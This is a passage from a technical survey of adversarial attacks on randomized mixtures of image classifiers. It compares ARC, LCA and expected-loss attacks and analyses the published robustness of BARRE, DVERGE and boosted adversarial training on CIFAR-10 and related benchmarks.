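| 120 degrees | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In this set-up, a single pass of ARC falls short of the worst case between about 60 and 74 degrees, just below the range where the expected-loss attack fails. LCA is correct at every angle if PGD takes small enough steps to find the narrow region just below 74 degrees.

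This agrees with the angle experiment of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, in which neither ARC nor the expected-loss attack was better at every angle. ARC had trouble at moderate angles, where only a precise perturbation fools both members, while the expected-loss attack had trouble at wider angles, where no perturbation fools both.

They attribute the difference to the gradients each attack follows. ARC uses one member's gradient at a time, while the expected-loss attack combines the gradients of all members. LCA uses only the gradients of the members in its pool, so it starts like ARC and becomes more like the expected-loss attack as the pool grows.

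### More members and more dimensions

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also tested the attacks in 128 dimensions on mixtures with different numbers of linear members. They placed the input at the origin and gave each member a random unit normal vector and a random distance to its boundary, typically around a quarter of the budget. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of members and averaged the errors that each attack caused.

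The average error fell for all three attacks as the number of members grew, and LCA's was always the highest. LCA also did best in every other combination of dimension and distances tested, although its lead varied widely.

The falling averages do not prove that the attacks get worse with more members, because the true worst case also becomes milder. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. To fool m perpendicular members whose boundaries are at distances d_1 to d_m, a perturbation needs a length of

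√(d_1² + … + d_m²)

If every distance were 0.25, a perturbation of length 1 could reach all the boundaries for at most 16 members. When the distances vary around the same average, the limit is lower. The experiment shows which attack is strongest, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues did not compute the optimum, so it does not show how much error LCA still misses.

LCA also has the advantage when members are nearly perpendicular. Each step towards a new boundary uses part of a shared budget, and ARC's formula uses more of it than the new member requires. LCA instead looks for a perturbation that divides the budget among all the members in its pool.

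### What changes for neural networks

None of these guarantees covers neural networks. A network's reverse hinge loss is not convex in the input, so PGD can stop at a local minimum. LCA can therefore fail to fool a pool of networks even when some perturbation would, and it may drop a member that it could have kept. ARC's guarantee depends on exact distances to the boundaries, but ARC can only estimate these distances for a network.

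Convexity can fail even for linear members if there are three or more classes. A member is then wrong when any other class scores higher than the correct one, and the inputs where this happens need not form a convex region. The attacker can restore convexity by targeting one wrong class, but may then miss perturbations that lead to a different wrong class. Only the exact method of Perdomo and Singer still works, because it checks every pattern of labels.

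Dbouk and Shanbhag attack networks by running ARC for many rounds. In each round, ARC replaces every member with a linear approximation at the current input. It estimates the distance to the boundary for each class other than the predicted one by dividing the difference in scores by the size of that difference's gradient. ARC then steps towards the nearest boundary. The approximation holds only near the current input, so a step-size parameter limits how far ARC moves in a round. For the maximum norm, however, Dbouk and Shanbhag got their best results by setting this limit to the full budget.

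Checking every class is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes, evaluating a two-member mixture took about 50 minutes with all 99 alternatives and less than 4 minutes with only the four highest-scoring ones. The measured robust accuracy differed by at most 0.13 percentage points between the two.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues adapt LCA to networks by targeting the wrong class with the highest score and relaxing the rule for the pool. LCA keeps any perturbation that raises the mixture's error, and the pool becomes the members that perturbation fools. Unlike the linear version, this version can drop a member in exchange for others with more total weight. In the three-member example, an attempt to add member 2 might end at a perturbation that fools members 2 and 3 but not member 1. The relaxed rule would accept it because the error rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

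### The cost of each attack

The main cost of attacking networks is computing gradients. With T steps and m members, the expected-loss attack computes T · m gradients, one per member in each step. ARC considers several classes for each member, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues put its total at no more than 4 · T · m. LCA runs T steps for each new member, with a pool that can grow from 1 to m, so it needs at most

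T · (1 + 2 + … + m) = T · m(m + 1)/2

| Members | Expected-loss attack | ARC, at most | LCA, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3T | 12T | 6T |
| 5 | 5T | 20T | 15T |
| 8 | 8T | 32T | 36T |

LCA's limit is lower than ARC's for up to six members, the same for seven, and higher for eight or more. But LCA reaches its limit only if it keeps every member, because each rejection shrinks the remaining pools.

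Comparing the attacks at equal numbers of steps would therefore be unfair. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave LCA 50 steps, ARC up to 200, and the expected-loss attack up to 500 with five restarts. For a mixture with five members, LCA could use at most 750 gradients, ARC 4,000, and the expected-loss attack 12,500. LCA was still the strongest attack on the adversarially trained mixtures, though not on every mixture they tested.

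No single attack is always the strongest, so an evaluator can run all three and keep the perturbation with the highest mixture error for each image. Adding another attack then never raises the measured robust accuracy, and any drop brings it closer to the true value.

### Related attacks since 2025

LCA, published in 2025, appears to be the latest attack designed specifically for mixtures. More recent work addresses related problems.

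*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) includes an attack on several models as an example of a wider class of optimization problems. The attacker looks for one perturbation that fools all the models, while adjustable weights reflect how hard each model is to attack. This resembles Perdomo and Singer's game, but the goal is to fool every model, which is wrong for a mixture when a single perturbation can fool only some of its members.

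Decision trees are difficult to attack for a different reason. Their outputs change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies collections of trees that are all nearly as accurate as the best one, and reports that there is no known efficient way to attack several trees at once. The joint attack tested in the paper was stronger across the whole collection than an attack on a single tree, but it became weaker as the number of trees grew. Without an exact attack for comparison, we cannot tell how much of that decline was due to real robustness.

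In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of perturbations that fools a chosen share of a collection of models, where a model counts as fooled if it is wrong on at least one perturbation in the set. In the four-member lattice, two perturbations are enough to fool all four models, for example one that fools {1, 2, 3} and one that fools {3, 4}.

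If a defender draws one member for each user and keeps it for the whole session, this number is how many different inputs an attacker has to submit to be certain of success.

The algorithm attacks all the models jointly, removes those it has fooled, and repeats the attack on the rest. If a joint attack fools none of them, the algorithm attacks one model alone. If each joint attack were optimal, the algorithm would fool all of 20 models using at most about four times the minimum number of perturbations. With PGD as the joint attack, the number it uses is only an upper bound on that minimum.

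One test of the method used 20 classifiers of handwritten digits, which were trained further on labels from a single teacher network. After this training, fooling 85% of the classifiers took substantially fewer perturbations, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. The classifiers' vulnerabilities now overlapped more.

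## How robust have trained mixtures turned out to be?

When researchers attacked trained mixtures with ARC or LCA, most were no more robust than a single adversarially trained network. The best gained about five percentage points of robust accuracy, far less than the first papers had claimed. Unless otherwise noted, the scores are for CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm.

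### Boosted adversarial training

The boosted adversarial training of Pinot and colleagues builds a mixture of two networks:

1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack the finished network on the training images and store the altered images.
3. Train the second network on the altered images with their correct labels.
4. Try a range of weights and keep those with the highest robust accuracy.

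A perturbation that fools the first network should then fail against the second. But the second network never trains against attacks aimed at itself.

On CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 55% under the expected-loss attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 40% and 26%. Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of first network. Pinot and colleagues had saved several versions of it during training. They used the version with the best accuracy on clean images as the 42% baseline, but built the mixture on the most robust version, which scored 46% by itself. The mixture therefore gained 9 points over its own first network.

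Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the method in 2022 with five types of network and four data sets. Their mixture of two ResNet-20 networks scored 61.10% under the expected-loss attack, while its first member scored 45.66% under PGD. Under ARC, the mixture's score fell to 40.71%.

The difference comes from the second network, which was trained to classify images altered to fool the first. It classified most such images correctly, but its accuracy was zero when PGD targeted it directly.

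### A ceiling on the score

An attack on the first network alone was enough to show that the mixture's accuracy could not exceed about 51%. Since the second network has no robustness, the limit is even lower. The weights were about 0.9 and 0.1. Consider an attacker who fools the first network wherever possible and the second network everywhere else. PGD fools the first network on 54.34% of the images, and the second is vulnerable on all of them, so the mixture's risk is at least

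0.9 · 0.5434 + 0.1 · 0.4566 = 0.5347

The mixture's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 46.5%, and the expected-loss attack overestimated it by at least 14 points.

The same calculation gives an upper bound for the other mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos, and WideResNet-28-4 is a larger network than ResNet-20. The ImageNet experiment used a perturbation budget of 4/255.

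| Data set and network | First network alone, PGD | Mixture, expected-loss attack | Mixture, ARC | Ceiling for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% | 51.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% | 29.5% |

The expected-loss score is above the ceiling in every row. The search for weights probably widened the gap, because it used the same attack to compare the candidates and so favoured weights at which the attack did badly.

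Dbouk and Shanbhag give ARC scores for both the mixture and its first network in eight cases, covering four data sets and two norms. The mixture was less robust in seven of them, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. In the table, every ARC score is also lower than the first network's PGD score, but these gaps exaggerate the loss because ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against a single network. Under ARC, the first ResNet-20 scored 42.36% on CIFAR-10, only 1.65 points more than the mixture.

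The exception is SVHN in the maximum norm, where the first network scored 49.01% under ARC and the mixture scored 52.01%. This apparent gain cannot be real. If the first network's robust accuracy is at most 49.01% and the second network's is zero, the mixture's cannot exceed 50% with any weights, or 49.2% with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. ARC must have missed some perturbations that work, though fewer than the expected-loss attack had missed.

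Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the mixture's weights, the number of attack steps and the budget. ARC was the stronger attack throughout. The mixture was most robust when the first network had all the weight, so the defender would do best to use that network alone.

According to Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) also independently broke boosted adversarial training. Its attack averaged the members' class probabilities and computed a single loss from the average.

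### Ensembles trained for diversity

Several older methods train a group of networks to make different mistakes. Their inventors meant them for averaged ensembles, but a defender can also draw one of the networks at random. Three of these methods appear repeatedly in the tests:

- ADP rewards the members for disagreeing about how likely each of the wrong classes is.
- GAL makes the members' gradients point in different directions.
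- DVERGE uses a form of adversarial training to make the members rely on different non-robust features, which are patterns that help with classification but that a small perturbation can change.

All three aim to stop perturbations built for one member from transferring to the others. By 2022, other researchers had broken ADP and GAL as averaged ensembles.

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a mixture of three DVERGE networks with equal weights. Each network withstood about 87% of the perturbations built for another member, but none of the PGD perturbations built for itself. The mixture scored 43.36% under the expected-loss attack, roughly the same as one adversarially trained ResNet-20, but 14.88% under ARC.

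The score of 43.36% was possible, unlike the 61.10% above. Three members with a risk of 1 each can form a mixture with a robust accuracy of up to 66.7% if no perturbation fools two of them. But the accuracy of 14.88% under ARC means that its perturbations fooled an average of 2.55 of the three networks. Most images therefore have perturbations that fool nearly all the members, even though a perturbation built for one member seldom fools another. Low transfer between members means only that an attacker who targets one member will not find these shared perturbations by accident.

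The same paper tested ADP and a fourth diversity method, TRS. ARC again did better than the expected-loss attack, and the difference was large for TRS. None of the individual networks was robust to attacks aimed at it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried a much simpler approach. They adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately, changing only the random initialization, and chose among them with equal probability. Each network had a robust accuracy of about 62% against perturbations of up to 128/255 in the Euclidean norm. Adding members made the mixture more robust, but using all eight raised robust accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The expected-loss attack and ARC gave similar results on this mixture, unlike on mixtures from boosted adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommended that future papers use independently trained members as a baseline.

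### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag followed this advice in 2023 when they introduced a training method called BARRE, short for "boosting algorithm for robust randomized ensembles".

BARRE trains the members one after another. The first gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains for 100 passes through the data. For each batch of images, BARRE attacks the whole mixture, including the new member, but updates only the new member on the altered images. Every ten passes, it also searches for better mixture weights.

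Including the new network in the attack is the main difference from boosted adversarial training. It prevents the new network from becoming robust to attacks on the others while remaining vulnerable to attacks on itself. The networks still get gradually weaker. With five ResNet-20 networks, the individual robust accuracies under ARC were 41.99%, 41.18%, 39.87%, 39.07% and 37.01%.

Training uses a version of the expected-loss attack, although ARC is stronger. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the second member of a ResNet-20 mixture against ARC instead, the mixture became more accurate on clean images but much less robust on test images. Its robust accuracy was much higher on the training images. They suspect that what a network learns from ARC's perturbations does not carry over well to new images.

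They compared BARRE with three alternatives. One was a single adversarially trained network, and another was a mixture of independently trained members. The third was a mixture of networks trained with MRBoost, the method from *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, which is meant for averaged ensembles. All the mixtures shared the same first member. The ResNet-18 mixtures had four members and the others had five. These are the robust accuracies under ARC, with the members attacked in random order:

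| Data set and network | One network | Independent members | MRBoost members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, BARRE gained 5.36 points over the single network. A mixture of independently trained networks gained 3.78 points, so most of the improvement came from having several networks to draw from. BARRE added the other 1.58 points, and it added less than one point for the two larger networks on CIFAR-10.

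BARRE seems to make the members' vulnerabilities overlap less. Its five ResNet-20 members averaged 39.8% robust accuracy, and their mixture scored 7.5 points higher. The independently trained members averaged 42.1%, but mixing them added only 3.7 points. BARRE makes the later members weaker, which offsets part of its larger gain from mixing.

The search for weights made no difference to BARRE's CIFAR-10 results. Equal weights gave the same robust accuracy for all three types of network.

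BARRE's extra 1.58 points also require more training computation. Each step of an attack on a mixture needs one gradient per member, so training the fifth member takes about five times as much attack computation as training the first. Training all five takes about 15 times as much as training a single network. Training five networks independently takes five times as much as training one, and a developer can train them in parallel.

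### Compared with averaged ensembles

The case for BARRE rests more on the cost of each prediction than on robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared four-member BARRE mixtures with averaged ensembles of four networks trained by MRBoost, again using ARC as the attack:

| Network | Averaged ensemble: clean / robust | BARRE mixture: clean / robust | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.96% / 46.34% | 75.95% / 46.44% | 324 million / 81 million |
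| MobileNetV1 | 80.14% / 49.36% | 79.54% / 49.38% | 1.2 billion / 312 million |
| ResNet-18 | 85.07% / 52.15% | 83.54% / 52.13% | 4.4 billion / 1.1 billion |

The mixture and the averaged ensemble had practically identical robust accuracies. The mixture needed about a quarter of the computation but was 0.6 to 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. With only two or three members, the averaged ensembles were more robust by at most 0.7 points.

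A defender could also spend the computation on one larger network. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* reports that its MRBoost ensembles did better than larger models trained as a whole. But in Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison, single networks could match MRBoost's ensembles in both robustness and computation, which would make such ensembles pointless for anyone who wants an efficient classifier.

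Mixtures do better on this test. The five-member ResNet-20 mixture had a robust accuracy of 47.35%, while a single MobileNetV1 scored 46.22% and needed almost four times as many operations per image. But the MobileNetV1 was more accurate on clean images, at 79.01% compared with 76.28%.

### The same kinds of mixture under LCA

All the BARRE scores above came from ARC, so a stronger attack could lower them. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested a stronger attack, LCA, on 21 CIFAR-10 mixtures. They downloaded most of the networks from public collections and trained the MRBoost networks themselves. All the mixtures used ResNet-20 except one, which used ResNet-18.

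Their main budget was 0.03, slightly below 8/255. This selection of their results shows accuracy on clean images and under each attack, with the lowest attacked score marking the strongest attack:

| Training method | Members | Clean | Expected-loss attack | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 89.4% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| GAL | 3 | 87.1% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL | 8 | 89.7% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
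| DVERGE | 3 | 89.8% | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 88.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 77.3% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 5 | 84.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| MRBoost | 5 | 73.7% | 46.3% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| MRBoost, ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| BARRE | 5 | 76.3% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

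Diversity training alone gives little robustness. None of the ADP, GAL or DVERGE mixtures kept more than 15% accuracy under the strongest attack. Every mixture trained with some form of adversarial training kept about 40% or more, but this training also lowered accuracy on clean images.

The three-member DVERGE mixture's score again depends heavily on the attack, ranging from 39.2% to 1.9%. At 1.9%, nearly every image has a single perturbation that fools all three networks.

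LCA was the strongest attack on all nine mixtures whose training included adversarial examples aimed at their own members (adversarial training, DVERGE combined with it, MRBoost and BARRE). Scores under LCA were on average 4.9 points lower than under ARC, and always at least 3.8 points lower. The expected-loss attack was also stronger than ARC on all of these mixtures except BARRE, although ARC had been stronger in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 tests. The number of steps may explain the difference, because the expected-loss attack was allowed far more steps than ARC in the 2025 tests.

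### Where LCA is not the strongest attack

At a budget of 0.03, the expected-loss attack did better than LCA on six mixtures, including the ADP mixtures with three, five and eight members. Two others were mixtures of five and eight undefended networks, where the difference hardly matters because every attack left at most 0.2% accuracy.

The sixth was the eight-member GAL mixture, where LCA was the weakest of the three attacks. Its score of 15.9% was four times that of the expected-loss attack. An evaluator who used only LCA would also have concluded that GAL becomes more robust with more members, since the LCA scores for three, five and eight members rose from 0.9% to 7.1% to 15.9%. The expected-loss scores fell from 14.5% to 11.5% to 3.9%.

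Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest an explanation for each method. ADP doesn't encourage the members' gradients to differ, so one direction probably works against all of them, which suits the expected-loss attack. GAL separates the gradients near the original image, but its members may still share vulnerabilities further away within the budget, and an attack that targets all the members can reach these if it runs for long enough.

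There were also exceptions at a smaller budget of 0.01. The expected-loss attack was the strongest on the eight-member ADP and GAL mixtures, and ARC was the strongest on the three-member ADP mixture. The expected-loss attack reduced accuracy on the GAL mixture to 44.5%, compared with 50.2% for LCA.

### How much of BARRE's gain remains?

BARRE scored 46.1% under LCA, the highest of any ResNet-20 mixture in the comparison. It led MRBoost by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points in Dbouk and Shanbhag's own tests. Some of that difference may come from training, since the MRBoost mixture that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 73.7%, while Dbouk and Shanbhag's reached 75.89%.

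The 2025 comparison does not include a single network, so it does not directly measure how much BARRE gains from mixing. The first member of BARRE's ResNet-20 mixture scored 41.99% under ARC at a budget of 8/255. The mixture's 46.1% under LCA is about four points higher, but the LCA test used a smaller budget, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that mixtures are often only as robust as a single model. As an example, they say that BARRE's five-member mixture performs similarly to the single ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper. The single network's published scores are 45.66% under PGD and 42.36% under ARC. BARRE's score is close to the first but clearly above the second. ARC is the stronger attack, so its score is the better estimate of the single network's robustness, and mixing does seem to give a modest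 gain.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

More recent defences that combine several classifiers have been tested differently. One of them, RESSAP (Memarzadehsaghezi et al., 2026), starts from an existing classifier and scores each input feature by how much the classifier's accuracy depends on it and how little that accuracy changes when the feature becomes slightly noisy. RESSAP uses these scores to choose several subsets of features, trains a weak classifier on each subset with added noise, and makes each prediction with a random selection of these classifiers.

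The RESSAP tests used synthetic data and a black-box attack called multi-line search, which looks for the decision boundary by querying the model with inputs along chosen directions. RESSAP increased the number of queries the attacker needed, but that does not show it would withstand a white-box attack such as ARC or LCA. There is reason for caution, because boosted adversarial training and DVERGE both looked robust until someone attacked their members properly.

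*Divided We Fall* tested its defence with white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The defence combines nine ResNet-18 networks. One first trains on clean images, four on images altered by a single gradient step, and four on images altered by PGD. All nine then train together with a component that weights their outputs for each input. The paper reports a clean accuracy above 90% and better robustness than earlier mixture-of-experts defences.

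This system makes no random choices when it predicts, so PGD can attack it as one large network. The paper's PGD attack used many steps, several restarts and gradients through the whole system. The paper presents the steady fall in robust accuracy under stronger attacks as evidence against hidden gradients, but the example with two members at 120 degrees showed that passing this check is not conclusive.

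The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's review has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, about 28 points higher than BARRE's best ResNet-20 result. Most of this gap is unrelated to mixing, because the single networks in Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 experiments scored only about 42% to 52%. Replacing one ResNet-20 with one ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy from 41.99% to 48.72%, more than BARRE gained by mixing five ResNet-20 networks. None of these studies mixed networks as robust as the best RobustBench models, so they don't show whether mixing would still add a few points at that level.

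## Why does a mixture usually end up about as robust as its members?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude from their tests of LCA that a mixture's robustness depends largely on how robust its members are. The evidence for this is strong, since no mixture of individually weak networks kept more than about 15% accuracy under the strongest attack at the study's main budget. They also conclude that a mixture is often only as robust as a single model, but this needs a closer look because they did not test a network on its own.

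### Does a mixture only match a single network?

This comparison is between BARRE's five-member mixture, from 2023, and a single ResNet-20 that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained in 2022. The 2022 paper used 200 passes through the data and a seven-step attack for training, while the 2023 paper used 100 passes, a ten-step attack and a different loss. Even so, the two papers' single networks are about equally robust under ARC, at 42.36% and 41.99%.

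The 2023 network is the better baseline because it is the first member of the BARRE mixture. Under ARC, the mixture beats it by just over five points. Luck in training is unlikely to explain the gain, because the five ResNet-20 networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained independently all scored between 41.9% and 42.3%. But the true gain could be smaller if ARC misses more perturbations against five networks than against one.

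LCA reduced the BARRE mixture's accuracy to 46.1%, but at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255 (about 0.0314). Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, the mixture's accuracy under LCA fell from 66.2% to 46.1%, or about one point for every 0.001. At that rate, it would be about 44.7% at 8/255. This is still 2.7 points above the first member's score under ARC, and the gap would be wider if LCA also lowered the single network's accuracy more than ARC did. So mixing probably still improves robustness under LCA, though the gain may be smaller than five points.

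An evaluator could measure the gain directly by attacking the mixture and each of its members in the same experiment, at the same budget. LCA works unchanged on a single network, where it reduces to PGD on the reverse hinge loss. But with 50 steps, it computes up to 750 gradients against five networks and only 50 against one, so the attack on a single network should get extra steps or restarts. The evaluator should also run ARC and the expected-loss attack, and repeat the experiment for several training runs.

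The LCA tests allow a fair comparison between mixtures of different sizes. In these tests, using eight adversarially trained networks instead of three raised robust accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### How often do two members fail separately?

An even mixture of two members improves on their average only at separately vulnerable points. We can rearrange the formula for its risk to find D, the share of such points. BARRE's first two ResNet-20 members have robust accuracies of 41.99% and 41.18% on CIFAR-10, and their mixture has 44.38%. Converting these to risks gives

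D = R_1 + R_2 − 2 · R(1/2, 1/2) = 0.5801 + 0.5882 − 2 · 0.5562 = 0.056

So only about 5.6% of the images are separately vulnerable. The same calculation for the other two-member mixtures of Dbouk and Shanbhag gives similar or smaller shares:

| Data set and network | First member | Second member | Mixture | Separately vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 41.18% | 44.38% | 5.6% |
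| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 44.56% | 48.32% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 46.48% | 50.51% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 18.22% | 19.13% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45% | 22.90% | 24.96% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15% | 22.26% | 25.37% | 4.3% |

The general bounds allow much higher robust accuracy. Given the risks of the two ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, a mixture could reach up to 71%. This would require every image on which the first member is vulnerable to be separately vulnerable. Those images make up 58% of the total, but only 5.6% are separately vulnerable. For all five BARRE members, the upper bound is 87%, while the mixture scored 47.35%.

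These shares are estimates, because all the inputs come from attacks that can miss perturbations. If the members' scores are correct, D falls by two points for every point that the two-member mixture's true robust accuracy is below the measured value, and reaches zero at 2.8 points. Larger mixtures scored more than 2.8 points lower under LCA than under ARC, so the true share could be well below 5.6%. Perturbations that ARC missed against the individual members would have the opposite effect.

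A five-member mixture has too many patterns of overlap to solve for, but we can compare how many members are vulnerable at an average image with how many the attacker's single perturbation fools. For BARRE's ResNet-20 mixture on CIFAR-10, about 3.0 of the five members are vulnerable, and ARC's perturbation fools 2.6 of them, or 87%. For independently trained members, the share is 94%.

### Why one perturbation fools several networks

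An adversarial example built for one network transfers if it also fools another. When a perturbation built for one member transfers to the other, the data point cannot be separately vulnerable. Dbouk and Shanbhag say transfer is why it is so difficult in practice to make a large share of points separately vulnerable.

Researchers have been trying to explain transfer since 2014. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an early suggestion was that adversarial perturbations line up closely with a network's weight vector, so networks with similar weights would share them. Later work found that this explanation fails for networks trained on ImageNet, while other work found that similar architectures have similar adversarial perturbations. The members of a BARRE mixture have the same architecture and training images, and each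 new member starts as a copy of the previous one.

Adversarial training might be expected to reduce transfer, but it can have the opposite effect. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network architectures adversarially on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. For the main test, they built perturbations on four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones, using 2,000 images. The attacker had no access to the larger networks. These are the average accuracies of the larger networks, where a lower number means more transfer:

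| Perturbations built on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained networks resisted perturbations from ordinary networks fairly well, but were most vulnerable to perturbations from one another.

Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same features. They used integrated gradients, which estimates which pixels matter most to a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks can learn to recognize an ostrich by its head and legs, so a perturbation that disguises these parts can fool many of them. A few example pictures are only suggestive evidence,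 but the explanation fits the results in the table.

The test used much larger perturbations than the mixture experiments did, with an attack budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. Even at 5/255, none of the adversarially trained networks kept more than 13% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly. An attacker can more easily fool several networks at once at 16/255, so the results may overstate transfer at the budget a mixture was trained for. The adversarially trained networks were also often wrong on clean images, which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to transfer. Neither problem explains why perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks were so much less effective against the adversarially trained networks.

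Mixing different architectures might help a little. When perturbations were transferred between adversarially trained convolutional networks, the type used in the mixture experiments, the target network's accuracy was 9.02%. Between vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it was 11.95%. Between the two types, it was about 22%, a figure inferred from the overall average. That is still a lot of transfer, and a mixture would also need its two types of network to be about equally robust.

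Some researchers think the danger of transfer is overstated. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen network. This uncertainty matters to a black-box attacker who has only one chance, but a white-box attacker can test each perturbation on every member of the mixture.

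The attacker's knowledge also weakens a more optimistic theoretical argument. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* includes a theorem about ensembles that take a majority vote. If an attack fools each model independently and not too often, the probability that it fools the majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, an attack that fools each of five models 20% of the time fools the majority only about 6% of the time. Even with independent failures, a mixture would still be fooled 20% of the time, because it uses only one member at a time. A white-box attacker also works against the independence assumption by looking for perturbations that fool several models at once.

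### Different gradients help only if the members are strong

The obvious remedy is to train the members to have different weaknesses. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the reasoning behind one such method, which matches the GAL method from the previous section. If the members' gradients point in the same direction at an image, their losses behave similarly around it, and they should share more adversarial examples. The training loss therefore includes a penalty for similar gradient directions.

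The TRS method extends this idea. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, its theoretical bounds show that attacks transfer poorly between members only if the members are smooth and have different gradients. Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a network only near the current input. If the members' outputs curve sharply, their gradients can differ at the original image and still point the same way a short distance from it.

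The training loss in *TRS* (2021) is the members' average cross-entropy on unaltered images plus the average of a penalty computed for each pair of members. Cross-entropy on unaltered images does not train a member to resist attacks, so any protection has to come from the penalty. The TRS networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested were not robust to attacks aimed at them individually.

One perturbation can fool two members even if their gradients are perpendicular, as long as their boundaries are close enough to the input. If both members are linear and their boundaries are at the same distance d, an attacker has to move the input by 1.41 · d to fool both, by the earlier formula for perpendicular members. The point is therefore separately vulnerable only if d is between about 71% and 100% of the budget ε. If d is smaller, a single perturbation within the budget can fool both members.

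Networks without adversarial training usually have boundaries much closer than this. In the tests by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, LCA reduced the accuracy of a mixture of three undefended networks to 1.7% at a budget of 0.01, a third of the main budget. A mixture of three DVERGE networks kept 31.2% accuracy at that smaller budget, so diversity gave some protection against small perturbations, but almost none remained at the main budget.

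Adversarial training moves the boundaries further away, so diversity has a better chance of helping. But training for diversity can also make the members less robust. By the formula for an even mixture of two members, it helps exactly when D rises by more than the combined increase in R_1 and R_2. If each member's risk rises by two points, D has to rise by more than four.

The LCA tests included adversarially trained mixtures with and without DVERGE. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, then under LCA at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03:

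| Members | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with DVERGE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.3% / 65.3% / 42.4% | 81.7% / 69.0% / 41.0% |
| 5 | 77.9% / 65.2% / 42.7% | 84.0% / 70.2% / 39.9% |
| 8 | 77.8% / 64.9% / 44.3% | 84.0% / 70.9% / 42.5% |

Adding DVERGE improved accuracy on clean images and at the small budget, but lowered it by 1.4 to 2.8 points at the main budget. Any gain from diversity was too small to make the mixture more robust there. Without scores for the individual members, we cannot tell how much weaker they became or whether their vulnerabilities overlapped less.

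### Later members get weaker

BARRE has no explicit diversity penalty, but its later members are also less robust, with the fifth ResNet-20 at 37.0% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy, however, rises from 73.2% for the first member to 77.6% for the fifth.

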